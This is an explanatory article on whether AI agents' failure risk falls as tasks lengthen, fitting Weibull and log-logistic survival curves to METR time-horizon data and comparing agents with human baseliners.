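# Does an AI agent's risk of failure fall as a task goes on? Weibull survival models of agent success

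## Task length, success rates and failure rates

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, which let it work through a task in many steps without a person's help. Agents succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones. Since 2025 some researchers have described this decline with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine part's failure. They ask whether an agent's risk of failing in the next minute stays the same, rises or falls as the task goes on. If the risk stays the same, long tasks are harder only because they contain more minutes. If it falls, an agent that has got through the first hour is more likely to get through the second than it was to get through the first.

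Fitting a Weibull curve is one way to find out whether an AI agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. This standard survival curve has a parameter for how risk changes over time. The approach builds on a simpler model that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed in May 2025. Ord used measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### How METR measures agents

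*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The METR team wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single decisions that take between one and 30 seconds. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a trading back-test about thirty times faster.

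In this line of research, a task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR measured this by timing skilled people, called baseliners, on the benchmark tasks. The HCAST baseliners were paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR's own employees timed themselves on the SWAA tasks. In all, Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves, and they set every RE-Bench task at eight hours.

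Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored every run, and the team converted each score to pass or fail. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at human performance, so an agent that got most of the way through a hard problem usually counts as failing.

The last step is a curve. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

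S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, and β sets how steeply success drops. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve is at 80%. In March 2025 the best agent in the study ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Ord's argument starts from these historical figures. The team also found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

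An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates. The fitted 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

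### The measurements at the end of 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73, all from HCAST, and removing 15. It also revised 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old one. METR attributes the change mostly to the different mix of tasks.

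METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already describes the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that few tasks remained that the best agents could not do. With so few failures on long tasks, the fitted horizon becomes very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it had.

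The newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The agents did less well on work that required judgment. When METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, they found none of the results useful.

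### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve S(t) gives the chance that something has not yet failed by time t. For agents, researchers use the share of runs that succeed at tasks of length t as S(t), and interpret it as the chance of getting through t minutes of work without a failure that ruins the attempt. The curve starts near 1 for very short tasks and falls towards 0 as tasks get longer.

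The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of task length, given no failure so far, per unit of length. Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of 60-minute tasks and 49% of 61-minute tasks. One in fifty of the runs that would have survived the first 60 minutes fails in the next one, so the hazard rate there is about 2% per minute. In symbols, with S′(t) for the slope of the survival curve,

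λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Adding up the hazard rate from the start of the task to length t gives the cumulative hazard:

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du = −ln S(t), and so S(t) = exp(−Λ(t))

The cumulative hazard, Λ(t), can go above 1 because it is not a probability. It is 0.22 where an agent's success rate is 80%, and 0.69 where the success rate is 50%. Plotting it against t makes the shape of a survival curve easy to judge. If the hazard rate is constant, the plot is a straight line through the origin. A falling hazard rate bends the line downwards, and a rising one bends it upwards.

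These terms come from settings where someone times each failure, as when an engineer switches on a thousand light bulbs and writes down when each one goes out. METR's data contain no such times. The t in these formulas is the time a human would need, so "the next minute" means the next minute's worth of human work, however long the agent takes over it. Each task has only one length, so a run at an eight-hour task yields a single pass or fail at t = 8 hours, and the score doesn't show whether things went wrong in the first hour or the last. The early part of the survival curve comes from other, shorter tasks.

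We can read the curve as the history of one long task only if we assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy to get through as a one-hour task. METR did not choose its tasks to satisfy this prefix assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it, particularly for the shortest tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the SWAA tasks stop and the HCAST tasks begin. The SWAA tasks use a simpler agent set-up, and their recorded times exclude the time a person spends taking in the context. A drop in S(t) at that point may be due as much to the change of task collection as to the increase in task length.

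In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and close to linear in the logarithm of time elsewhere. Success therefore hardly falls between two and 30 minutes, which in a survival model means that the hazard rate there is close to zero. Agents are unlikely to almost stop failing two minutes into a task and start again at 30 minutes. More likely, the two-minute tasks in the suite are hard for their length, or the 30-minute tasks are easy for theirs.

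If every human time were too long by the same factor, the survival curve would stretch along the time axis and the horizon would move, but whether the hazard rate rises or falls would not change. Errors that vary with task length could change that. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths are expert judgments, and for tasks of eight hours or more the share is 26 out of 31. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The analysis could not test for one bias: stronger baseliners may have been given the harder tasks, which would distort the shape of a survival curve as well as its scale.

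### Ord's constant-hazard model

The simplest survival curve has a hazard rate that never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it describes METR's agents well enough. With a constant rate λ the cumulative hazard is λt and the success rate is exp(−λt). Writing T50 for the 50% time horizon, this is the same as

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, so the 50% horizon can be called a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling the task length squares the success rate. The agent's hazard rate is constant at ln 2 / 60, or about 1.2% per minute of human work. The model is therefore memoryless, which means that if this agent has survived three hours of a four-hour task, it has a 50% chance of surviving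 the fourth, the same as it had for the first.

Ord reasons that a task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. If a task of length t consists of t/d steps of length d, and the agent completes each with probability p independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability p^(t/d). This probability falls exponentially with t, with hazard rate −ln(p)/d. One-minute steps at 99% reliability give a half-life of about 69 minutes. According to Ord, the steps need not be equal. The model requires the odds of success to depend only on total length, so they are the same for a 60-minute task, six ten-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

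This is a strong requirement, and METR's idea of a task does not fit it well. METR wants its long tasks to be coherent pieces of work that can't be trivially split up, and says that a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of what came before. An agent might find later steps harder, because it has more to keep track of, or easier, because it has learned how the system works. The model assumes these effects are absent or cancel out.

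Ord takes a good exponential fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier errors. But the hazard rate counts only the errors that cause a run to fail. An agent that repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would still have a constant hazard rate, though a lower one, if the unrepaired mistakes occurred at random. Agents were getting better at recovering by 2025. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and only two of 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, which is not obviously the failure of a single step in a sequence.

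The model makes testable predictions. If the hazard rate is constant, the horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The table shows these horizons for a half-life of 59 minutes. It also gives Ord's rough estimates of how long after the 50% horizon each one would reach a given length, if horizons double every seven months.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length at a 59-minute half-life | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
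|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 19 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | 0.152 | 9 minutes | about 2 years |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 51 seconds | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5 seconds | about 6 years |

The delays would be about half as long at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports for late 2026. The model also accounts for METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace (doubling times of 212 and 213 days). If agents' hazard rates halve every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months.

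Only the first row of the table can be compared with a published measurement, because METR does not report horizons at 99%. Measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured about 15. The measured 80% horizon is therefore 0.25 times the 50% horizon, compared with a predicted 0.32. Ord considers that close, and within the margin of error. For 15-minute tasks, the model predicts 84% success and METR's curve gives 80%, a difference too small to justify rejecting the model.

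Kwa and colleagues describe 80% horizons as about a fifth as long as 50% horizons across their models, which is further from the constant-hazard prediction than the ratio for the one agent Ord used. The cumulative hazard at the 80% horizon is always 32% of the cumulative hazard at the 50% horizon. If an agent builds up that 32% in the first 20% of the 50% horizon, its hazard rate is higher early on than later. The ratio partly reflects METR's choice of logistic curves, but it suggests a falling hazard rate.

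### What Ord left open

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two, and because a constant rate of failure is the simplest assumption. Ord did not formally test the curves against each other, but said that someone should.

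Such a test has to find fairly small differences in noisy data. METR's two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a β of about 1. With that value, the logistic curve gives 33% success at twice the 50% horizon, or about two hours, while Ord's squaring rule gives 25%. Tasks of the same length vary so widely in difficulty that a gap of eight percentage points could easily come from the choice of two-hour tasks in the suite. The curves differ more on tasks many times longer than the horizon, but METR had few such tasks and agents in 2025 had few successes on them.

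Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. METR's human baseliners succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would put them at 25% by three hours, 12.5% by six and about 6% by twelve, but at twelve hours they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at going back and fixing a subtask that went wrong, which would point to a real weakness in how agents work. Another possible explanation, according to Ord, is that the human curve pools people of different ability. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the stronger people, so the pooled curve would flatten even if every individual had a constant hazard rate. Each agent has its own curve, which avoids this problem, though Ord notes in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could flatten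 an agent's curve in the same way.

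## The Weibull curve and how it is fitted to pass-or-fail results

Ord's exponential curve cannot show a changing hazard rate, because the rate is its only free parameter. The Weibull curve adds a second parameter for the change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s is a length of time, like t, and the shape κ is a positive number without units. Engineers have long used this curve to model the lifetimes of machine parts. Hamilton (2026) fitted it to METR's results in a January blog post. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) included it among eleven alternatives to the usual logistic curve.

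### From the curve to the hazard rate

The cumulative hazard is −ln S(t), which for a Weibull curve is (t/s)^κ. Its slope is the hazard rate:

λ(t) = (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1)

If κ is below 1, the exponent κ−1 is negative, so the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. If κ is 1, the exponent is zero, so the rate is 1/s at every length and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the rate rises. The hazard rate also equals κ·Λ(t)/t, where Λ(t) = (t/s)^κ is the cumulative hazard. This is κ times the average rate from the start of the task up to t, so with κ = 0.6, the hazard rate at any point is 60% of its average up to that point.

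At t = s the success rate is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the shape. The 50% horizon is T50 = s(ln 2)^(1/κ), and substituting it for s gives a form that is easier to use:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

Doubling the task length multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^κ, which is 2 when κ = 1, about 1.5 when κ = 0.6 and about 1.3 when κ = 0.37. The table compares four curves that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

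| Shape κ | Hazard rate per minute at 6 minutes | At 1 hour | At 2 hours | Success rate on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.8% | 0.43% | 0.28% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.69% | 0.53% | 35% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.55% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 14% |

A Weibull hazard rate can only move in one direction. If an agent's failure rate fell over the first hour of task length and rose after that, the fit would still return a single κ for the whole range. A single κ also can't show local irregularities, such as the stretch between two and 30 minutes where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes.

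### Infant mortality, decay and wear

Reliability engineers have a standard example for each kind of shape. IEEE's reference page *Weibull distribution* links a shape below 1 to "infant mortality". Some parts in a new batch have manufacturing defects and fail soon after being switched on, so the failure rate starts high and then falls as those parts leave the batch. No individual part has to become more reliable. A shape of exactly 1 describes random failures whose rate doesn't change with age, as in radioactive decay. Shapes above 1 describe wear, as when an old tyre is more likely to burst in the next mile than a new one.

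For agents, a shape above 1 would be consistent with small mistakes accumulating until the agent fails the task, and a shape below 1 with the risk being highest at the start, when the agent has to understand the task and choose an approach.

Both Hamilton and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, also compare a shape below 1 with the Lindy effect. The effect is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians reckoned that a show would last as long again as it had already run. In its strict form, expected remaining life is proportional to age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, shows that this rule requires a power-law survival curve. Under a power law, the hazard rate is inversely proportional to age, so it halves whenever age doubles.

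When κ is below 1, a Weibull hazard rate falls as the task goes on, but more slowly than under the strict Lindy rule. With κ = 0.6, doubling the task length lowers it by only 24%. Suppose an agent has this κ and a 50% horizon of one hour. Once past the first hour, it has an even chance of lasting another 2.2 hours. Once past ten hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 4.5 hours, whereas the strict Lindy rule would raise the 2.2 hours tenfold, to 22.

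### The scale and Hamilton's λ

Hamilton and Ord use λ for the Weibull curve's other parameter. Hamilton's λ must be a rate that falls as s rises, because Hamilton describes it as the average hazard or basic error rate and finds that it is lower for stronger models, which have a larger s. It is easy to misread because Hamilton also calls it the scale, which in the most common notation is a length of time, like s.

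Two such rates are in common use. One is λ = 1/s, with S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ), and the other is λ = s^(−κ), with S(t) = exp(−λt^κ). Hamilton's post has no formula that shows which one it uses. Ord writes that λ "uniformly shrinks the hazard rate at all times", which is true of both because, for a fixed κ, a lower λ reduces the hazard rate by the same proportion at every task length.

The two definitions of λ can rank curves differently when the curves have different shapes. Suppose two curves both have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, but the first has κ = 0.6 and a scale s of about 111 minutes, while the second has κ = 0.37 and a scale of about 162 minutes. The first curve has the higher λ if λ is 1/s (0.0090 against 0.0062), but the lower λ if λ is s^(−κ) with time in minutes (0.059 against 0.152). So a reader can't infer from similar λ values whether an agent or a human has the longer horizon,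 unless their shapes are also similar.

### Fitting without failure times

In a survival study with recorded failure times, a part that failed after 200 hours contributes the probability density of failing at 200 hours, λ(200)·S(200), to the likelihood, and the researcher can see directly whether failures cluster early or late. METR's data record whether a run failed but not when. A success on a task of length t shows that no failure occurred by t, while a failed run shows only that one occurred at or before t. Statisticians call such records current status data.

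The likelihood is the probability of the observed results under a given curve. Each successful run contributes S(t) to it, and each failed run contributes 1 − S(t), however early it went wrong. The shape can be estimated only by comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths.

For one agent, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = Σ wᵢ [ yᵢ ln S(tᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − S(tᵢ)) ]

where yᵢ is the share of the agent's runs at task i that succeeded, tᵢ is the task's length and wᵢ is a weight. For a Weibull curve, ln S(tᵢ) is simply −(tᵢ/s)^κ. A computer searches for the s and κ that make the sum as large as possible. METR uses this same sum for its logistic curve, so switching to the Weibull means changing the formula for S and nothing else.

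METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The suite's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, the largest of which has 20 tasks. The weighting makes that family count about 4.5 times as much as a family with one task, instead of 20 times as much. To get confidence intervals for its horizons, METR resamples families, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks, and refits the curve each time.

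The logarithm gives unexpected results a large influence on the fit. A failed run lowers the sum by 0.69 where the curve puts success at 50%, but by 6.9 where it puts success at 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this with its logistic fit for Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The curve became much steeper, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A Weibull fit has the same weakness because it uses the same likelihood.

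### The fit as a straight line

Taking logarithms of the Weibull curve twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln S(t)) = κ ln t − κ ln s

Plotting ln(−ln S) against ln t gives a straight line with slope κ that crosses zero at t = s. Fitting the curve is therefore a form of regression. METR's logistic fit is closely related, but its straight line in ln t is the log odds of success, ln(S/(1−S)), with slope −β.

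Suppose an agent succeeds at 84% of six-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks.

- At six minutes the cumulative hazard is −ln 0.84 = 0.174, and its logarithm is −1.75.
- At one hour the cumulative hazard is −ln 0.50 = 0.693, and its logarithm is −0.37.
- The vertical distance between the points is 1.38. The horizontal distance is ln 60 − ln 6 = 2.30.
- The slope is 1.38/2.30, so κ is about 0.6. The line crosses zero at s = 111 minutes.

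The same calculation works without the second logarithm. When the task became ten times as long, the cumulative hazard became four times as large. Under a constant hazard rate it would also have grown tenfold, so the later minutes must have added less risk than the early ones. An agent with a constant rate and the same one-hour horizon would succeed at 93% of six-minute tasks. This agent's success rate on those tasks is nine percentage points lower, and that difference gives κ = 0.6.

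With two task lengths and two parameters, the line passes through both points exactly, and maximum likelihood gives the same answer. Fitting real data requires the full likelihood, because an agent's runs at a single task often all succeed or all fail. The observed success rate S is then 1 or 0, which makes ln(−ln S) infinite, so most tasks could not be plotted.

The straight line also shows how much the estimate of κ depends on the easiest tasks. Suppose the agent still succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, and the only other measurement is at one minute. If it succeeds at 99% of one-minute tasks, κ is 1.03 and the hazard rate is nearly constant. With four more failures per hundred runs, its success rate is 95%, κ is 0.64, and the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. METR's suite also changes from SWAA tasks to HCAST tasks at about one minute, and the two sets differ in more than length.

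### An agent one hour into a two-hour task

The shape parameter κ affects how likely an agent is to finish a task once it has survived part of it. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has worked for an hour on a two-hour task without a fatal mistake. Its chance of finishing is S(2 hours)/S(1 hour). At κ = 1 this is 25%/50%, or 50%, as in Ord's memoryless model. At κ = 0.6 it is 35%/50%, or about 70%. At κ = 0.37 it is 41%/50%, or about 82%.

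These figures are forecasts for such an agent only under the prefix assumption, because they are based on reading the curve as a single process that unfolds within a task. Without that assumption, the 70% means only that the agent succeeds at the longer tasks 70% as often as at the shorter ones.

### The hazard rate in METR's own curve

METR chose its logistic curve to summarise success rates, without any claim about hazard rates. Read as a survival curve, it has one all the same. The curve S(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^β) is log-logistic, and its hazard rate is

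λ(t) = (β/h)(t/h)^(β−1) / (1+(t/h)^β)

When β is below 1, the numerator falls and the denominator rises as t grows, so the hazard rate falls throughout. It also falls throughout when β is exactly 1, where the rate is 1/(h+t). When β is above 1, the rate rises until t = h(β−1)^(1/β) and then falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives a quick way to check whether β is at most 1 using only METR's published horizons. This is true exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The typical ratio of one fifth that Kwa and colleagues reported corresponds to a β of 0.86.

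METR's curve already implied a falling hazard rate for most agents when Ord proposed a constant one. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post written in reply to Ord, lists the slopes that METR's code produced in 2025. METR takes logarithms to base 2, so dividing its slopes by −ln 2 gives β. Twelve of the 14 agents had a β between 0.71 and 0.95, and METR's human baseliners had 0.56. The other two agents were GPT-3.5, at 1.13, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 1.01. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the implied hazard rate rises for about the first 40 seconds of task length and then falls.

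Two known biases push these values down. Noise in the task lengths flattens any curve of success against length, and a penalty on steep slopes in METR's code made every fitted curve slightly shallower until METR removed it in March 2026. In Zhao's own fits, which omit the penalty, β is above 1 for 15 of 32 models on METR's original suite but for only one of 20 on the enlarged suite. GPT-5, one of the 15, has a β of 1.11, and its implied hazard rate rises until about 17 minutes, well before its 50% horizon of 121 minutes on that suite, and then falls.

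β and κ are not on the same scale, so a β of 1 does not mean a constant hazard rate. A Weibull curve with the same 50% horizon as a log-logistic curve, and the same steepness at that point, has κ = β/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72β. A β of 1 thus corresponds to a κ of 0.72, and the humans' 0.56 to a κ of 0.40. An agent would need a β of about 1.39 to match the exponential curve around its 50% horizon. The two families also agree closely on the agent that is an hour into its two-hour task. With β = 1 its chance of finishing is 67%, compared with 70% for a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

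The Bradley–Terry post also shows how a log-logistic curve could arise without any process unfolding in time. Suppose a task is as hard as its hardest part. Each part is represented by a random number, so longer tasks have more numbers, and the agent's ability is represented by another set of random numbers. The agent succeeds if its highest number exceeds the task's highest. If the agent has n numbers and the task has m, each of the n + m is equally likely to be the highest overall, so the chance of success is n/(n+m). If m is proportional to task length, this is METR's curve with β = 1. The implied hazard rate falls because an agent whose highest number already exceeds many of the task's numbers probably has a very high one. The order of the parts doesn't matter, and the agent does not improve as it goes.

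Ord replied to the post that a more natural model would have the agent face the parts one by one, with a chance of failing at each. The post acknowledges that its model ignores failures on all but the hardest part, just as the constant-hazard model ignores recovery from small errors.

### Testing one curve against another

The exponential curve is a Weibull curve with κ fixed at 1, so the two models are nested. The Weibull's best fit can therefore never be worse than the exponential's, and Ord gives little weight to a better fit alone. To test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, statisticians usually double the gain in log-likelihood. If κ were 1 and all the runs were independent, the result would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples. A result above 3.84 is therefore evidence against the exponential curve, and a confidence interval for κ that excludes 1 leads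 to much the same conclusion.

METR's runs are not independent in this sense. Eight runs at one task share whatever makes that task unusually easy or hard, so treating them as independent evidence about task length makes the interval for κ too narrow. Resampling whole tasks or task families is safer. Hamilton published intervals based on resampling individual runs, but reports that resampling tasks gave similar ones. Ord changed his mind because every agent's κ came out significantly below 1.

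The Weibull and log-logistic curves are not nested, meaning that no value of κ or β turns one into the other, apart from limiting cases in which both are flat or vertical. Testing a parameter's value therefore cannot settle which curve fits better, and the threshold of 3.84 does not apply. Hamilton compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards likelihood and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalties cancel and the criterion favours whichever curve has the higher likelihood. METR instead left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. The two curves score nearly the same on both measures.

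Neither the exponential nor the log-logistic curve is a special case of the other. Ord originally compared these two by eye in 2025, and a formal version of that comparison would have shown only which fitted better. If the Weibull curve is the alternative, a constant hazard rate corresponds to one value of its shape parameter, which can be tested.

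## Fitted shapes for AI agents and for human baseliners

Hamilton published Weibull fits to METR's data on 23 January 2026. The post starts from Peto's paradox, which is that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as humans and live longer, yet do not get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals evolved better ways to suppress errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents have anything similar, or whether their failure rate stays the same however long the task.

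### Hamilton's estimates

Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve to the results of each of 14 language models, and did the same for METR's human baseliners. Hamilton also resampled the runs and checked the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which fits all the agents at once. It treats each agent's parameters as draws from a shared distribution, so an agent with few informative results gets an estimate closer to the average. It also gives a range of plausible values for each parameter.

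Every fitted shape κ was below 1, for both agents and humans. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art agents and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton sets aside the estimate for GPT-2, the oldest model. Kwa and colleagues could not run GPT-2 as an agent and entered a zero for it on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so its curve describes only tasks of a few seconds.

The other parameter, λ, was orders of magnitude lower for the newest models than for the oldest, and lowest for humans. Hamilton found no correlation between κ and a model's size or accuracy. On these estimates, progress in AI has reduced the overall rate of failure without changing how that rate varies with task length. Hamilton was wary of this result because each fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data, and the weaker models fail at nearly all but the shortest tasks.

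On 3 February Hamilton reran the analysis on newly released METR data, which included Claude Opus 4.5, and reported no real change. The λ values of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were now similar to the human value, but humans still had a lower κ. Hamilton inferred that humans are better at correcting errors, if the Weibull curve is the right model. In that case, larger models would not be enough to make agents reliable on long tasks, and developers would also have to train agents so that their hazard rate falls more steeply during a task.

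If λ is 1/s, two curves with the same λ cross at the task length where both predict 37% success. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, found such a crossing in METR's logistic fits. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the baseliners' was 98 minutes, but the curves crossed at about 4.5 hours, where the human curve is at about 37%. This suggests that Hamilton's λ is 1/s, and it shows how a difference in shape alone can put GPT-5 ahead on shorter tasks and behind on longer ones.

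### Why Ord gave up the constant hazard rate

Ord had treated the constant hazard rate as a null hypothesis. On 4 February 2026 Ord accepted Hamilton's estimates as evidence against it, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord describes the agents' κ values as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range.

The 14 low values of κ are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the agents all attempted the same tasks. If the suite's short tasks happen to be hard for their length, every agent's κ comes out too low. Kwa and colleagues found that even after allowing for task length, agents tended to do unusually well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40.

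Ord also points out that a low κ is neither good nor bad in itself. Suppose an agent with κ = 0.6 and a human with κ = 0.37 both have a 50% horizon of one hour. The agent succeeds at 84% of six-minute tasks and the human at 74%, but on eight-hour tasks the agent succeeds 9% of the time and the human 22%. An agent with a constant hazard rate and the same horizon would succeed at 93% of the six-minute tasks and 0.4% of the eight-hour tasks.

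Hamilton's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A flat curve produces this combination, so Ord expected a κ close to the human one. Hamilton instead estimated a κ like other agents' and a λ like the humans'. Ord suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

The choice of fit and of tasks probably explains much of the puzzle. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR's logistic slopes on the original suite, per doubling of task length, were −0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.38 for humans and −0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another recent agent. In the notation used here, these are β values of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.84. The Weibull curves that match these slopes at the 50% horizon have κ of about 0.42, 0.40 and 0.60. In this fit, then, Claude Opus 4.5 has a human shape, as Ord expected.

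Claude Opus 4.5 does not stand out in other fits. Zhao left out METR's penalty on steep slopes, dropped tasks with fewer than two runs, and got a β of 1.00 for this agent on the same suite. On the enlarged suite, Zhao got 0.80, which corresponds to a κ of 0.58. Hamilton's February rerun came just after METR enlarged the suite and probably used the new results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 looks ordinary. METR's published horizon for this agent was also very uncertain, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warned readers in January 2026 to take that interval seriously.

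### Checking the human value

In 2025, Ord read two points off METR's human curve, about 50% success at an hour and a half and over 20% at 12 hours. These are enough to check the human κ without refitting the curve. The cumulative hazard is 0.69 at the shorter length and at most 1.61 at the longer one. It grows by a factor of at most 2.3 when the task is eight times as long, so κ is at most about 0.4. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 and the same 50% horizon gives 22% success at 12 hours.

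The contrast with a constant hazard rate is larger than Ord's paper suggests. Ord calculates that a constant hazard rate would give success rates of 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at 12, which halves the rate each time the task doubles in length. Doubling the length should square the success rate, so the correct predictions are 6.25% and 0.4%. The human success rate at 12 hours was therefore more than fifty times what a constant hazard rate would give.

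METR's logistic fit gives humans a 50% success rate on 98-minute tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks, which implies a κ of about 0.34 between those two lengths. Since all these calculations use the same human attempts, the low value does not depend on the choice of curve. However, we can't tell from these calculations whether the attempts fairly measure what skilled people can do.

### The people behind the human curve

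Kwa and colleagues call the time horizon they measured for human baseliners artificially low and not directly comparable with the agents' horizons. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so the researchers expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but they measured about 1.5 hours. The baseliners' overall success rate is also unclear. The paper reports 286 successes on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but it gives the number of attempts as 558 in one passage and 454 in another, so the rate is either 51% or 63%.

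Pay was part of the problem. METR's baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus $25 to $150 an hour in bonuses for success and speed, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Kwa and colleagues say this encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Other baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, or stopped for unclear reasons such as boredom or an interruption.

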